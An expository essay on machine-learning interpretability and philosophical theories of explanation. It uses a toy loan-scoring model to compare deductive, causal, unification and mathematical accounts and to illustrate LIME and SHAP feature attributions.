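# Machine-Learning Interpretability and Theories of Explanation in Law, Biology and Cognitive Science

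## What can be explained about a model's output

Machine-learning interpretability is research that tries to make trained models and their outputs understandable to people. Much of this work is also called explainable AI (XAI). *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz 2022), a review of the philosophical literature on the subject, reports no agreed distinction between the two names. Researchers usually call their results "explanations", whether these are simplified copies of a model, scores for the importance of each input or maps of the steps inside a network. Law, biology, cognitive science and philosophy had theories of explanation long before any of these existed, and the theories differ about what an explanation has to do.

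*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the wish to explain a machine's output back to MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s with a significant component for explanations. The way AI systems are developed has changed since then.

### Trained models

A model here is a mathematical function that takes numbers as input and computes an output, such as a probability, a risk score or the next word of a text. Each variable or piece of data in the input is an input feature, such as an applicant's income or a word in a sentence. The weights, often called parameters, are numbers that set how much each quantity counts in the calculation. In a neural network, the calculation runs through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. The result is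 the neuron's activation, which goes on to the next layer.

According to Beisbart and Räz, programmers fully determine the predictions of a traditional, rule-based program, but in machine learning they specify only how an algorithm learns to make predictions. In supervised learning, the dominant form, the algorithm works through examples labeled with the right answer (such as old loans marked with whether the borrower repaid) and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to those answers. Language models are trained in a similar way on a far larger scale. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes the procedure: the weights start at random values, the model predicts the next word of a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times, and a model can have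 billions or trillions of weights.

A model's builders can read every one of its parameters. They can also record every activation while the model handles a particular prompt, which is like having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode at each neuron. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, therefore prefers the term "glass box" to "black box". In Harvard's *'A beautiful puzzle'* he says that researchers can see all the numbers and "just don't know what it means yet". One difficulty is that the computation has too many steps for a person to follow in a reasonable time. Another, on Beisbart and Räz's account, is that so many neurons interact that scientists cannot easily match their activity to anything a person would recognise in the data.

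A model's internal structure also has no designer who could explain it. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts such software with generative models, which he describes as "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the general architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm. Nobody plans the structure that emerges, so there is no document in which to look up what a given weight is for.

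Researchers disagree about how deep this ignorance goes. Single neurons long seemed to respond to unrelated things, which made models harder to explain; a famous one in an image model reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. The essay's working hypothesis is that most neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of weights. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found its definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). More data came in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the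 essay's technical companion, that neurons can be described concisely and are predictable. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even if most neurons are understandable, describing what each one does does not yet explain how they worked together to produce a particular output.

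### A refused loan

It helps to have a model so small that none of these difficulties arise. Suppose that a lender has trained a model on its records of past loans, and that training has produced the following risk score. Every applicant starts at 20 points. A low income adds 30 points and missed payments add 40. Where an applicant has both, the score rises by a further 10. The lender refuses anyone who scores 50 or more. If *L* is 1 for an applicant with a low income and 0 for anyone else, and *M* does the same for missed payments, the whole model fits on one line:

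score = 20 + 30*L* + 40*M* + 10*LM*

Only four kinds of applicant are possible.

| Low income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 20 | approve |
| yes | no | 50 | refuse |
| no | yes | 60 | refuse |
| yes | yes | 100 | refuse |

The applicant has a low income and has missed payments. Her score is 20 + 30 + 40 + 10 = 100, and the lender turns her down. Real credit models use many more variables, but this invented example is enough to define some terms.

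A local explanation concerns a single output, such as this applicant's 100 points, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, here all four rows of the table. A local explanation can be accurate and still mislead anyone who applies it to other cases. For example, "Your low income added 40 points" is accurate for this applicant, because low income adds 30 points by itself and another 10 when combined with missed payments. For an applicant with no missed payments, low income adds only 30.

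Explanations also differ in where they come from. The loan score has its explanation built in, because anyone with the formula can work out any decision by hand. Some researchers want developers to build such models from the start. If the lender uses a large network instead, someone has to produce a post-hoc explanation, which is one made for a finished model whose design does not provide it. Common post-hoc tools are the surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, and feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in an output. Both distinctions can apply to the same tool, since a surrogate may imitate a network for all applicants or only for those similar to a particular applicant.

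Beisbart and Räz, following the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, use "post-hoc" only for techniques that study the relation between inputs and outputs and leave aside how the model works. In a wider sense, any explanation of a finished model is post-hoc. The wider sense seems more convenient, because research on the internal workings of networks also starts from models that nobody designed to be readable.

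### What "Why was I refused?" can ask

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and the thing that explains it the explanans. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) traces much of the confusion in the field to researchers who leave the explanandum unclear. They may be trying to explain the model's prediction, the real-world quantity it predicts, or some element inside the model. The refused applicant can run into the same confusion. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The formula answers the first question but may reveal little about the second, since a model can predict well from a stand-in for the real cause. For example, missed payments might go along with default because both result from unstable work, which the score doesn't include.

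Even if she asks only about the lender's decision, her question is still ambiguous. The model is fully visible, so opacity cannot be the cause.

She may want to know which facts about her made the difference. The table shows that she would have scored 60 with a higher income and the same payment record, and 50 with a clean record and the same income. The lender would have refused her in both cases, yet it would be odd to tell her that neither her income nor her missed payments mattered. Courts have met this difficulty in cases where either of two causes would have been enough to bring about the harm, and the law has developed tests of causation partly in response. Philosophers have theories of counterfactuals, i.e. of what would have happened if things had been different, and of contrastive explanation, which treats her question as "why refusal rather than approval?".

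An engineer may take the same words as a question about what computation ran. The answer then has to include the extra 10 points for the combination, even though without them the applicant would have scored 90 and all four decisions would be the same. A list of the four decisions would also give every applicant the same decision as the model, without any addition. So two models can agree on every decision, and on which changes to an applicant would reverse it, while computing it differently. For this kind of question, biology has theories about how parts and their activities together produce what an organism does, and cognitive science has theories about the levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. Researchers who look for circuits, the subsets of a network's components that carry out one task, have noticed the similarity to biology. Futurism's *Scientists Now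 Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism* reports that Josh Batson of Anthropic, speaking to MIT Technology Review, called the work "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike mathematics or physics.

Knowing what a model computes doesn't explain why training produced that computation. The formula adds 40 points for missed payments, and not 15, because of the loan records and the training procedure. Borrowers with missed payments may really have defaulted far more often, or the records may have come from one bad year. Evolutionary biology similarly separates how an organ works from how the species came to have it. The two questions are easy to confuse because both can be asked with "why". Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that "why" can mean either "how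 come?" or "what for?". Fewer researchers study training history than finished models. Naomi Saphra, whose work Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Interpretability* lists under September 2025, thinks that most studies of language models concentrate too much on the finished product, and she looks for the reasons models work as they do in the record of their training.

The applicant may instead be asking whether the refusal was justified, that is, whether the lender was entitled to make it. A complete causal account does not settle that, because the lender could show exactly how the score reached 100 and still be in the wrong, for instance if a clerk had entered another customer's missed payments in her file. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, distinguish such "why-should" questions from "why" questions. Theories relevant to "why-should" questions come mainly from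 law, where people have long had to decide what counts as a reason for a decision and who is owed one. Beisbart and Räz suggest that the right to an explanation in European data-protection law arguably concerns justification rather than explanation in the scientific sense. They add that an account of the reasons will need some explanation of how the decision came about, so the two are not fully separate.

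What an explanation should include also depends on who receives it. Developers want explanations that help them find faults, auditors want documentation, and a refused applicant may mostly want to know what to do next. Martens and colleagues describe a lender that sends an applicant a ranking of the 100 most important features, when the useful message would have been that another $200 of income was enough for approval. Psychology and cognitive science have studied what people ask for and accept as an explanation, and Miller's review draws on both. In Martens and colleagues' view, a good explanation fits the recipient's mental model, which is her working picture of the matter.

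However, some of their own examples show that fit with the listener cannot be the only standard. A lender might cite "employment stability" to an applicant who finds this plausible, although the model doesn't use it. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, the usual term for how closely an explanation matches what the model does. But a faithful explanation can also be inadequate. Suppose a lender truthfully tells a woman that she would have received the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request, but deliberately omits that she would also have received it as a man. The lender has told her about facts that made a difference, but has withheld the one she would need in order to ask whether the refusal was justified.

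### The claim of a gap

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) are a well-known source of the complaint that machine learning conflates such questions. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, they claimed that machine learning had "essentially re-purposed" the word "explanation". In their view, the word has a relatively well-defined technical meaning in law, cognitive science, philosophy and the social sciences, which they call the "explanation sciences" and which have produced a large body of research on the types and purposes of explanation. In machine learning, they argued, it had come to mean mostly a simplified approximation of a complicated model. They thought such approximations were closer to scientific models, which are useful to experts who know where they fail, than to anything a person affected by a decision would recognise as an answer to "why?".

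They support the charge of neglect with a finding by Miller and two colleagues, who reviewed a curated reading list for explainable AI and found no paper on it that used social-science work on explanation. This is decent evidence that computer scientists were not reading that work, but weaker evidence that their methods fail to explain, because a method may meet a standard that its inventors never looked up.

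The other half of the claim, that "explanation" has a settled meaning in other fields, is more doubtful. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves report that philosophers disagree over whether explanations are always contrastive and whether it matters if they are. Six years later, Martens and colleagues found that definitions of explanation vary significantly from field to field. The older disciplines may instead have several well-developed theories, some of them competing, each of which suits some of the applicant's questions better than others. The charge against machine-learning researchers would then be that they offered "explanations" without saying which question they meant to answer. That charge has to be checked separately for each notion of explanation.

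The claim also dates from 2019 and concerns the methods then in wide use. Interpretability research has since turned largely to model internals. This research programme, known as mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain networks by finding the causal structure inside them. By September 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier laboratory had a team studying what its own AI is doing. The original complaint does not directly apply to circuits, because a circuit is not a simplified copy of a model's inputs and outputs. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that the newer work raises its own foundational questions about what explanation is, and that philosophers do not have ready-made answers to all of them.

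## Whether listing a network's weights explains its output

Suppose the lender replaces its one-line formula with a network of a billion weights and sends the refused applicant a printout of every weight, the order of the calculations and the input numbers that represented her. Her score follows with certainty from the printout, and anyone with enough time could calculate it. Most people would still say that the lender had explained nothing to her. Philosophers who have applied theories of scientific explanation to machine learning disagree about whether that judgment is right.

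### Four accounts of scientific explanation

The modern discussion goes back to a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. On Hempel's deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means "relating to laws"), we explain an event by deducing a description of it from true premises. At least one premise must be a law, and the deduction must fail without it. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close to the ball. The one-line loan score seems to fit this pattern too. The formula and the cut-off of 50 serve as the laws, the applicant's low income and missed payments are the particular facts, and the refusal follows.

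Hempel added inductive-statistical explanation for events that no law makes certain. In this kind of explanation, a statistical law and the particular facts make the event highly probable. For example, we can explain a patient's recovery from a streptococcal infection by saying that she took penicillin and that most such infections clear up with it.

Philosophers later found arguments that meet Hempel's conditions but explain nothing. In the best-known case, a flagpole's height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics entail the length of the pole's shadow, and seem to explain it. The length of the shadow, the position of the sun and the same laws also entail the pole's height, but nobody thinks a pole is ten metres high because of its shadow. Irrelevant premises cause a different problem. Suppose somebody hexes some salt and stirs it into water. All hexed salt dissolves in water,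 so one can deduce that this salt will dissolve, but the hex is not why it dissolves.

Both problems occur in the loan score. The four possible scores are all different, so a score of 100 together with the formula entails that the applicant has a low income. The deduction is valid, but her score didn't cause her low income. The problem of irrelevance arises for an applicant with a low income and a clean record. He scores 20 + 30 = 50, and the formula multiplies the 40 and the 10 by zero. Changing those two numbers wouldn't change his score, yet a complete list of weights includes them. Similarly, when a neuron in a large network has an activation of zero, the weights on its outgoing connections have no effect on that output. The printout still includes them and doesn't show that they contributed nothing.

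Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account of 1984 instead explains an event by showing which causal processes and interactions led to it. A causal process carries its own structure, or a mark, continuously through space and time. A car carries a scratch along as it drives, so it is a causal process, but its shadow carries nothing and is not. An interaction happens when two processes meet and change each other, as when the sound wave from noise-cancelling headphones meets the noise in opposite phase. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Hempel's theory deals only with logical form, whereas Salmon's depends on real processes and entities. Salmon's account therefore solves the flagpole problem, because the pole causes the shadow by blocking the light and the shadow doesn't cause the pole.

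Philip Kitcher kept deduction but judged explanations by how they fit together. On his unification account, science explains by deriving many kinds of phenomena from a few patterns of argument. For example, physicists can use Newton's laws to derive the path of a thrown ball, the tides and the orbits of the planets, changing only the masses, positions and velocities.

### The argument that complexity makes no difference

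In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that neural networks have been explainable all along. They rely on Hempel's two accounts, on Salmon's, and on a newer one that explains a phenomenon by the parts and activities that produce it. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A phenomenon is explainable if there is an explanation of it.
2. What makes something an explanation is the kind of premises it has and their connection to the explanandum, for example deduction from laws. Whether anyone understands it or finds it satisfying is irrelevant.
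3. Adding true detail changes neither of these. A deduction from a thousand laws is still a deduction from laws, and a complicated causal process is still a causal process.
4. So adding complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable.
5. All four accounts apply to neural networks as they would to any other phenomenon.
6. So the outputs of a neural network are explainable, however large the network is.

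They call step 4 the indefeasibility thesis. For step 5, they use a network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. A deductive-nomological explanation of one classification lists the weights in all 18 layers, the connections between them, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the image goes into the most probable class. This list is the printout described at the start of the section.

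Erasmus and colleagues argue against the common belief that developers have to give up explainability to get accuracy. If their argument works, a more accurate and more complex network is harder to understand but no less explainable. They report that recent philosophers of understanding mostly agree that understanding a phenomenon requires both having an explanation of it and something that depends on the person, such as a grasp of the explanation. Someone who fails to understand may therefore still have an explanation. A student can have a correct explanation in front of her for weeks before she understands it, and the engineer who built a network may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not.

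Most of the argument depends on step 2, which Räz (2024) rejects in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. He holds that an explanation must have a basis in fact and that people must be able to grasp it, at least with adequate training. Citing the whole history of an output, including the model, the training data and the training process, therefore does not explain it, because nobody can take in so much. Räz adds that reasoning gains little from having Hempel's form, since some rather poor explanations have it too.

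Erasmus and colleagues accept that their view counts some bad explanations as explanations, and they regard this as a drawback that comes with doing science. That answer seems better for irrelevant weights than for the flagpole. A list with superfluous items may be a poor explanation that someone can improve by removing them. The deduction of the applicant's income from her score has no superfluous items to remove. It runs in the wrong direction, from output to input, and a definition that counts it as an explanation is probably too broad.

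This dispute is partly about the word "explanation", but it also has a practical side. If Erasmus and colleagues are right, the lender that sends the printout has given an explanation, and an applicant who wants more has to ask for what Erasmus and colleagues call an interpretation.

### Interpretation as a step from one explanation to another

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to make it more understandable, producing a second explanation. Interpretability is the possibility of doing this. They sort interpretations in three ways, and the loan score is small enough to illustrate each.

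An interpretation is total if it changes every part of the explanation, including the explanandum. Suppose the printout refers throughout to a variable *v*, and someone finds out that *v* stands for missed payments. Replacing the letter everywhere gives a new explanation about the effect of missed payments. A partial interpretation leaves some part unchanged. One can keep the explanandum and find other premises for it, or keep both and find a shorter deduction.

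An explanation is local or global only relative to another explanation. It is local if it covers only a subset of what the other covers. For applicants with a clean record, the formula simplifies to 20 + 30*L*, which is local relative to the whole formula and global relative to an explanation of one applicant's score.

The remaining distinction is how closely the new explanation matches the old one. Dropping the extra 10 points gives 20 + 30*L* + 40*M*, an approximation that is right for three kinds of applicant but gives the fourth 90 points instead of 100. The four-row table of scores is isomorphic to the original formula, which means it has the same content in another form. Erasmus and colleagues point out that understanding one of two isomorphic explanations doesn't guarantee understanding the other. A person may follow the table but not the formula. They also discuss imitating a network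 with a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions. A small tree is easy to follow but inaccurate. A tree that closely imitates a useful network tends to be very large, and then its only remaining advantage is that trees are familiar.

Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the definition, which is that nobody can tell whether an interpretation has succeeded without a separate view about what makes explanations understandable. Páez raises another difficulty, about approximations, in *Axe the X in XAI*. Erasmus and colleagues hold that explanations have to be true of the world, which philosophers call factivity, but a simplified copy of a model isn't strictly true of the model. The formula without the extra 10 implies that the refused applicant scored 90, which is false. So some of the most common interpretations would not produce explanations in Erasmus and colleagues' sense,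 unless one weakens the claim to "roughly 90 to 100 points" or limits it to the decision.

### Laws, hidden parameters and causes

Páez thinks the claim that networks are explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if the claim is that someone can always give a true account of what produced the output. He gives several reasons for thinking that this isn't always possible, and some are better than others.

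One reason is that weights are not laws. Hempel required laws to be general, and he excluded any statement that amounts to a finite list of particular facts. A description of a trained network is such a list: one connection has a weight of 0.31, another has −1.2, and so on. This seems right as an objection to the bare printout. However, the lender's formula also applies to every future applicant, and it supports conclusions about cases that never occur, such as that the refused applicant would have scored 60 with a higher income. Laws support such conclusions, unlike summaries of past data. Páez's chapter is inconsistent on this. He first calls machine-learning models "akin to a law of nature" to argue that Hempel's account of single events can't cover them, and later he finds "nothing general" in a trained model.

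One can repair the argument by treating the weights, like the input, as particular facts. The general premise is then that any network with this architecture and these weights turns this input into that output. This premise mentions no particular network, so Hempel's restriction doesn't exclude it. But it is a truth of arithmetic, not a law of nature, so the repaired argument is a calculation from particular facts, unlike the example of the steel ball and the magnet.

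Páez also claims that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, the ones between input and output, and so nobody can know whether a description of them is true. He supports this with a textbook definition, which calls a model identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks usually aren't identifiable. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orders.

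This concerns what someone could infer about the parameters from data. Training leaves one particular setting of them in a file, and anyone who has the file can read each number and recompute the output as a check. The point therefore applies only to people without the file, such as the refused applicant and the users of many commercial models. From the lender's decisions alone, the applicant could not even tell whether the formula contains the extra 10 points. The printout might explain the decision, but she doesn't have it, so whether an output is explainable depends partly on who has access.

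A related complaint is that nobody can understand how the weights relate to the input features. Páez attributes this to non-linearity, which means that the effect of changing one input depends on the others. The loan score is also non-linear, because it adds an extra 10 points for the combination, yet anyone can follow it. Large networks are hard to follow mainly because they have so many of these dependencies. Erasmus and colleagues would call this a failure of understanding, and they never denied that such failures occur.

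Erasmus and colleagues treat the calculations in each layer as causal processes and the signals between neurons as causal interactions. Páez replies that this is only an analogy, because the network passes on numbers, which are not physical quantities that carry a mark through space. He accepts that the computer running the network undergoes real electrical processes, but he sees no way to match these with the mathematical operations. He also cites the philosopher Juan Durán, who argued that each run of a program uses a different set of physical elements.

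Under Salmon's definition, Páez seems to be right about the numbers, but the point about hardware is weaker. Engineers design computers so that physical states correspond to numbers in a known way, and one run can have a causal explanation even if another run uses different memory cells. A better objection is that such an explanation would mostly be about the wrong things. It would trace currents and voltages, and the applicant's low income would appear only as a pattern of charges.

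The inductive-statistical account does worse. Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain a network's accuracy, treating details of the training procedure as the statistical laws and the training images as the particular facts. The mammogram network agreed with expert assessments in 77% of test cases across four categories of density, and in 90% when a hospital later used it. Páez objects that Hempel meant to explain individual events and that training details are not statistical laws. Also, networks with far more parameters than their training data seem to require should memorise those data and do badly on new cases, but often they don't. Räz reports several proposed explanations, none of them satisfactory. If the training procedure and the data were enough to derive a network's accuracy, this puzzle would already be solved.

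### Prasetya's objection from unification

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya accepts that complexity makes no difference on the accounts that Erasmus and colleagues chose, but they left out Kitcher's unification account. On that account, explanation comes in degrees. A set of argument patterns explains more if it covers a wider range of phenomena, needs fewer kinds of premises, and is stringent, meaning it strictly limits what may be filled in. More complex premises therefore make an explanation worse, and the indefeasibility thesis is false.

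Prasetya applies this to the mammogram network. The network covers a narrow range because it only classifies breast tissue, and it needs a huge number of premises because every weight is one. It does well only on stringency, since its inputs can only be numbers that represent the pixels of an image. So the network is explainable in some senses but not in this one, unless someone finds a small set of principles from which the weights follow.

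The part about range is now dated, since a large language model can write a letter, translate it and correct the arithmetic in it. The part about premises depends on what counts as a premise. When astronomers apply Newton's laws, they fill in the mass of each planet, and nobody counts each mass as a further law. If we treat the weights in the same way, the network has a very compact pattern, in which each neuron multiplies, adds and applies its rule. But the printout would still not explain the output, because the pattern would not be stringent. Large enough networks can approximate any continuous function, so a pattern that accepts any weights would fit almost any outputs.

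Erasmus and Brunet answered Prasetya in the same journal in 2022. Páez describes their answer as parasitic on the claim that deductive-nomological explanations work for networks. If Páez is right, their answer gives that claim no independent support, and the doubts about treating weights as laws apply to their answer too. Erasmus and Brunet could also question Kitcher's account, which has critics, but Prasetya notes that every other account in the dispute does too.

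### Explaining a model as one explains mathematics

If the general premise in the repaired printout is arithmetic, it may be a mistake to look for laws and causes. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, proposes treating models as mathematical objects and explanations of their outputs as similar to explanations in mathematics. A model is a function, distinct from any machine that runs it. When a computer with a faulty chip prints the wrong score, the error is in the machine, and the model is unchanged.

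On this view, an explanation shows how one thing depends on another, without claiming that one causes the other. Buijsman takes the framework from James Woodward's theory of interventions but drops the causal requirement. The output depends on the input, and the model depends on its training data. His example is face-recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Their training data consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, and the accuracy gap shrank after developers made the data more representative.

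The flagpole problem arises again here, because mathematical dependence often runs in both directions. Some philosophers reply that the backward direction is indeterminate. Many different inputs can lead to the same output, so a change in the output doesn't settle what the input would have been. Buijsman doesn't think this reply is enough, because there are tools that calculate the single nearest input for which a model would have given another answer. The loan score is an even simpler counterexample, since each score belongs to only one kind of applicant.

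His own solution appeals to the order of execution. A computer running the model reads the input before it calculates the output, and if someone overwrites the output by hand, the input doesn't change. This gives the right result for the applicant's income and her score, but it relies on the causal order in the machines, so the explanation isn't purely mathematical.

Some explanations really are purely mathematical. Suppose that 20% of women and 10% of men carry a disease, and that a model assigns everyone a risk between 0 and 1. It would seem fair if the average risk for each sex equalled the actual share of carriers. It would also seem fair if carriers had the same average risk *a* in both sexes, and healthy people the same average risk *b*. Then:

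0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 0.2 (women)

0.1*a* + 0.9*b* = 0.1 (men)

Doubling the second equation and subtracting the first gives *b* = 0, and therefore *a* = 1. Only a model that never makes a mistake can satisfy all three conditions. This is a simple case of a theorem that Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues published in 2016. Buijsman uses the theorem as an example of explanation by constraint, a term from the philosopher Marc Lange. The theorem explains why developers repeatedly have to trade one kind of fairness against another. The weights of a particular model could show that this model is unfair in some respect, but not why every imperfect model has to be. Buijsman concedes that the order of execution doesn't help here, because the theorem isn't about any particular program. He concludes that different explanations of machine learning get their direction from different sources.

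### Understanding as the aim

Páez prefers the term "understandable AI" to "explainable AI". He thinks that philosophers have tried for long enough to define explanation and that users of AI need something else anyway. His account of understanding draws on the philosophers Henk de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski. On this account, a person understands a thing if she can use what she knows about it, especially to work out what would happen if something were different. De Regt's example is a student who can say that carbon dioxide causes global warming. She knows the cause, but she doesn't understand the warming until she grasps how the two are connected, which requires some model of the greenhouse effect.

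One advantage of this proposal is that researchers can test for understanding. Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), who asked people to name the decisive factor in a system's advice and then predict its advice in new situations. Participants who saw only counterfactual examples did no better on either task than those who received no explanation. Those who saw rules did better at naming the decisive factor, but not at predicting the advice. By this standard, neither kind of explanation gave people an understanding they could apply to new cases.

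Páez also drops the requirement that understanding be based on truths. He allows simplified models that are only "true enough", partly because no one can check many claims about what would have happened. This reason is good for history or climate but rather weak for machine learning, where anyone who can run the lender's model can enter a higher income and see the new score. A simplified model may leave out most of the original's workings, but its answers about what the original would do are still either right or wrong.

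Páez agrees with Erasmus and colleagues more than their titles suggest. Both identify the problem as a lack of understanding, and both expect the remedy to vary with the user. They disagree mainly about whether an unaltered printout of the weights counts as an explanation. If understanding consists in making correct "what if" inferences, the printout contains the answers in principle, but a person can extract them only by carrying out the computer's calculations.

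### Which account fits which explanandum

Räz proposes to classify explanations by both the part of machine learning being explained and the parts used to explain it. These parts include the data, the training procedure, the model, and the function from inputs to outputs that the model computes. For example, a person may want to explain an output using the model alone, or the function using the model and its training. The older accounts look less like rivals when sorted in a similar way.

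| Explanandum | Account that fits best | What does the explaining |
|---|---|---|
| One output of a fixed model | Deduction, with arithmetic in place of laws | Weights, architecture and input |
| A word that a language model picks at random | Inductive-statistical | The probabilities that the model computed |
| A wrong result from a faulty machine | Causal-mechanical | Physical processes in the hardware |
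| Similar behaviour across many inputs or models | Unification | A few shared principles, if there are any |
| A limit that holds for every model | Mathematical, by constraint | A theorem |

The second row needs some explanation. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the program around it often draws one at random. The weights and the prompt entail the probabilities but not which word is drawn. If the drawn word had a probability of 95%, Hempel's statistical account applies. If it had a probability of 2%, the account gives no explanation, although the same calculation produced both numbers. A person who also knows the starting value of the random-number generator can, in principle, explain the word by deduction.

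In the third row, deduction gives the wrong answer. If a memory chip flips one digit during the calculation, the score deduced from the weights and the input differs from the one the machine prints. Only the physical process explains the printed score.

Hempel's accounts don't apply to the fourth row because they cover single events. A complete description of a simple model can provide the kind of explanation in that row, as the loan formula does for all four kinds of applicant. For a large network, a complete description is again the printout of its weights, and researchers would have to find shared principles before unification could explain much.

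None of these accounts is much help to the applicant who asks which facts about her made the difference. A deduction that her application would be refused may use both her low income and her missed payments as premises, but its logical form does not show whether either alone would have been enough.

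## Simplified models and feature scores as explanations

A loan applicant who asks which facts about her made the difference might expect a list of those facts with a number beside each. Many tools produce such lists, including LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for inputs like hers, while SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide her score among her input features. Both can work from the model's outputs alone, so a lender can use them on a network too large for anyone to read.

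### Fitting a local surrogate

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the input as a set of components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by switching off some of the components at random.
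3. Run the original model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original input.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, with a limit on how many components it may use.

If *f* is the original model, *g* the linear one and *w*(*z*) the weight of a copy *z*, the fit makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ *w*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

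The coefficients of *g* are the numbers on the list. For the refused applicant there are only four possible copies, so we can do the fit by hand. If the weights are those in the table, the best linear model is 15 + 37*L* + 47*M*.

| Low income | Missed payments | Weight | Score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| yes | no | 0.5 | 50 | 52 |
| no | yes | 0.5 | 60 | 62 |
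| no | no | 0.2 | 20 | 15 |

This surrogate reproduces every decision, although all its scores are wrong. A linear model has no term for the extra 10 points, so the fit spreads the error over the four rows and puts most of it where the weight is lowest. The coefficients would be 35 and 45 with equal weights, and close to 40 and 50 if the last row had almost no weight. The analyst chooses how quickly the weights fall, and the lender's model does not determine that choice.

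With a large network, LIME can test only a sample of the possible copies, so two runs may give different lists. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Imprecise lists can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the held-out test posts. For one post, LIME's list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An engineer who sees such a list can check the data, so the list only has to be a good hint, whereas the applicant may have no other information to rely on.

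### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists developed to divide a group's winnings among its members. Start from a baseline, add the applicant's features one at a time, and note how much each addition changes the output. The result can depend on the order, so take the average over all orders. As a formula, the share of feature *i* is

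φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. Here *n* is the total number of features, |*S*| is the number in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* have the applicant's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

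Take as the baseline an applicant with neither fact, who scores 20. There are two orders:

- Low income comes first and raises the score from 20 to 50. Missed payments then raise it from 50 to 100. The contributions are 30 and 50.
- Missed payments come first and raise the score from 20 to 60. Low income then raises it from 60 to 100. The contributions are 40 for missed payments and 40 for low income.

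Low income gets (30 + 40) / 2 = 35 points, and missed payments get (50 + 40) / 2 = 45. The sum is 80, the gap between 20 and 100. The rule therefore splits the extra 10 points equally.

Lundberg and Lee argue for this rule by showing that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The baseline and the shares must add up to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME also produces Shapley values if one chooses its weights in a particular way. For the loan, those weights force the surrogate to be exact for the applicant and for the baseline. The surrogate becomes 20 + 35*L* + 45*M*, which is 5 points too high for anyone with only one of the two facts.

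However, the 35 points are an average. Low income moves the score by 30 points for an applicant without missed payments and by 40 points for one with them, so an applicant who reads the 35 as the effect of her own income is mistaken.

### Compared with what?

The proof that Shapley values are the only solution depends on a prior choice of what counts as a missing feature. As Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, a loan model can only score people who have some salary, so an analyst cannot remove an applicant's salary to see what happens. The analyst has to substitute another salary, and it is unclear which one. Images raise the same problem. Replacing parts of a picture with grey makes the pixels that were already grey seem to have no effect. Blurring the picture instead makes only fine texture seem to matter, not colour.

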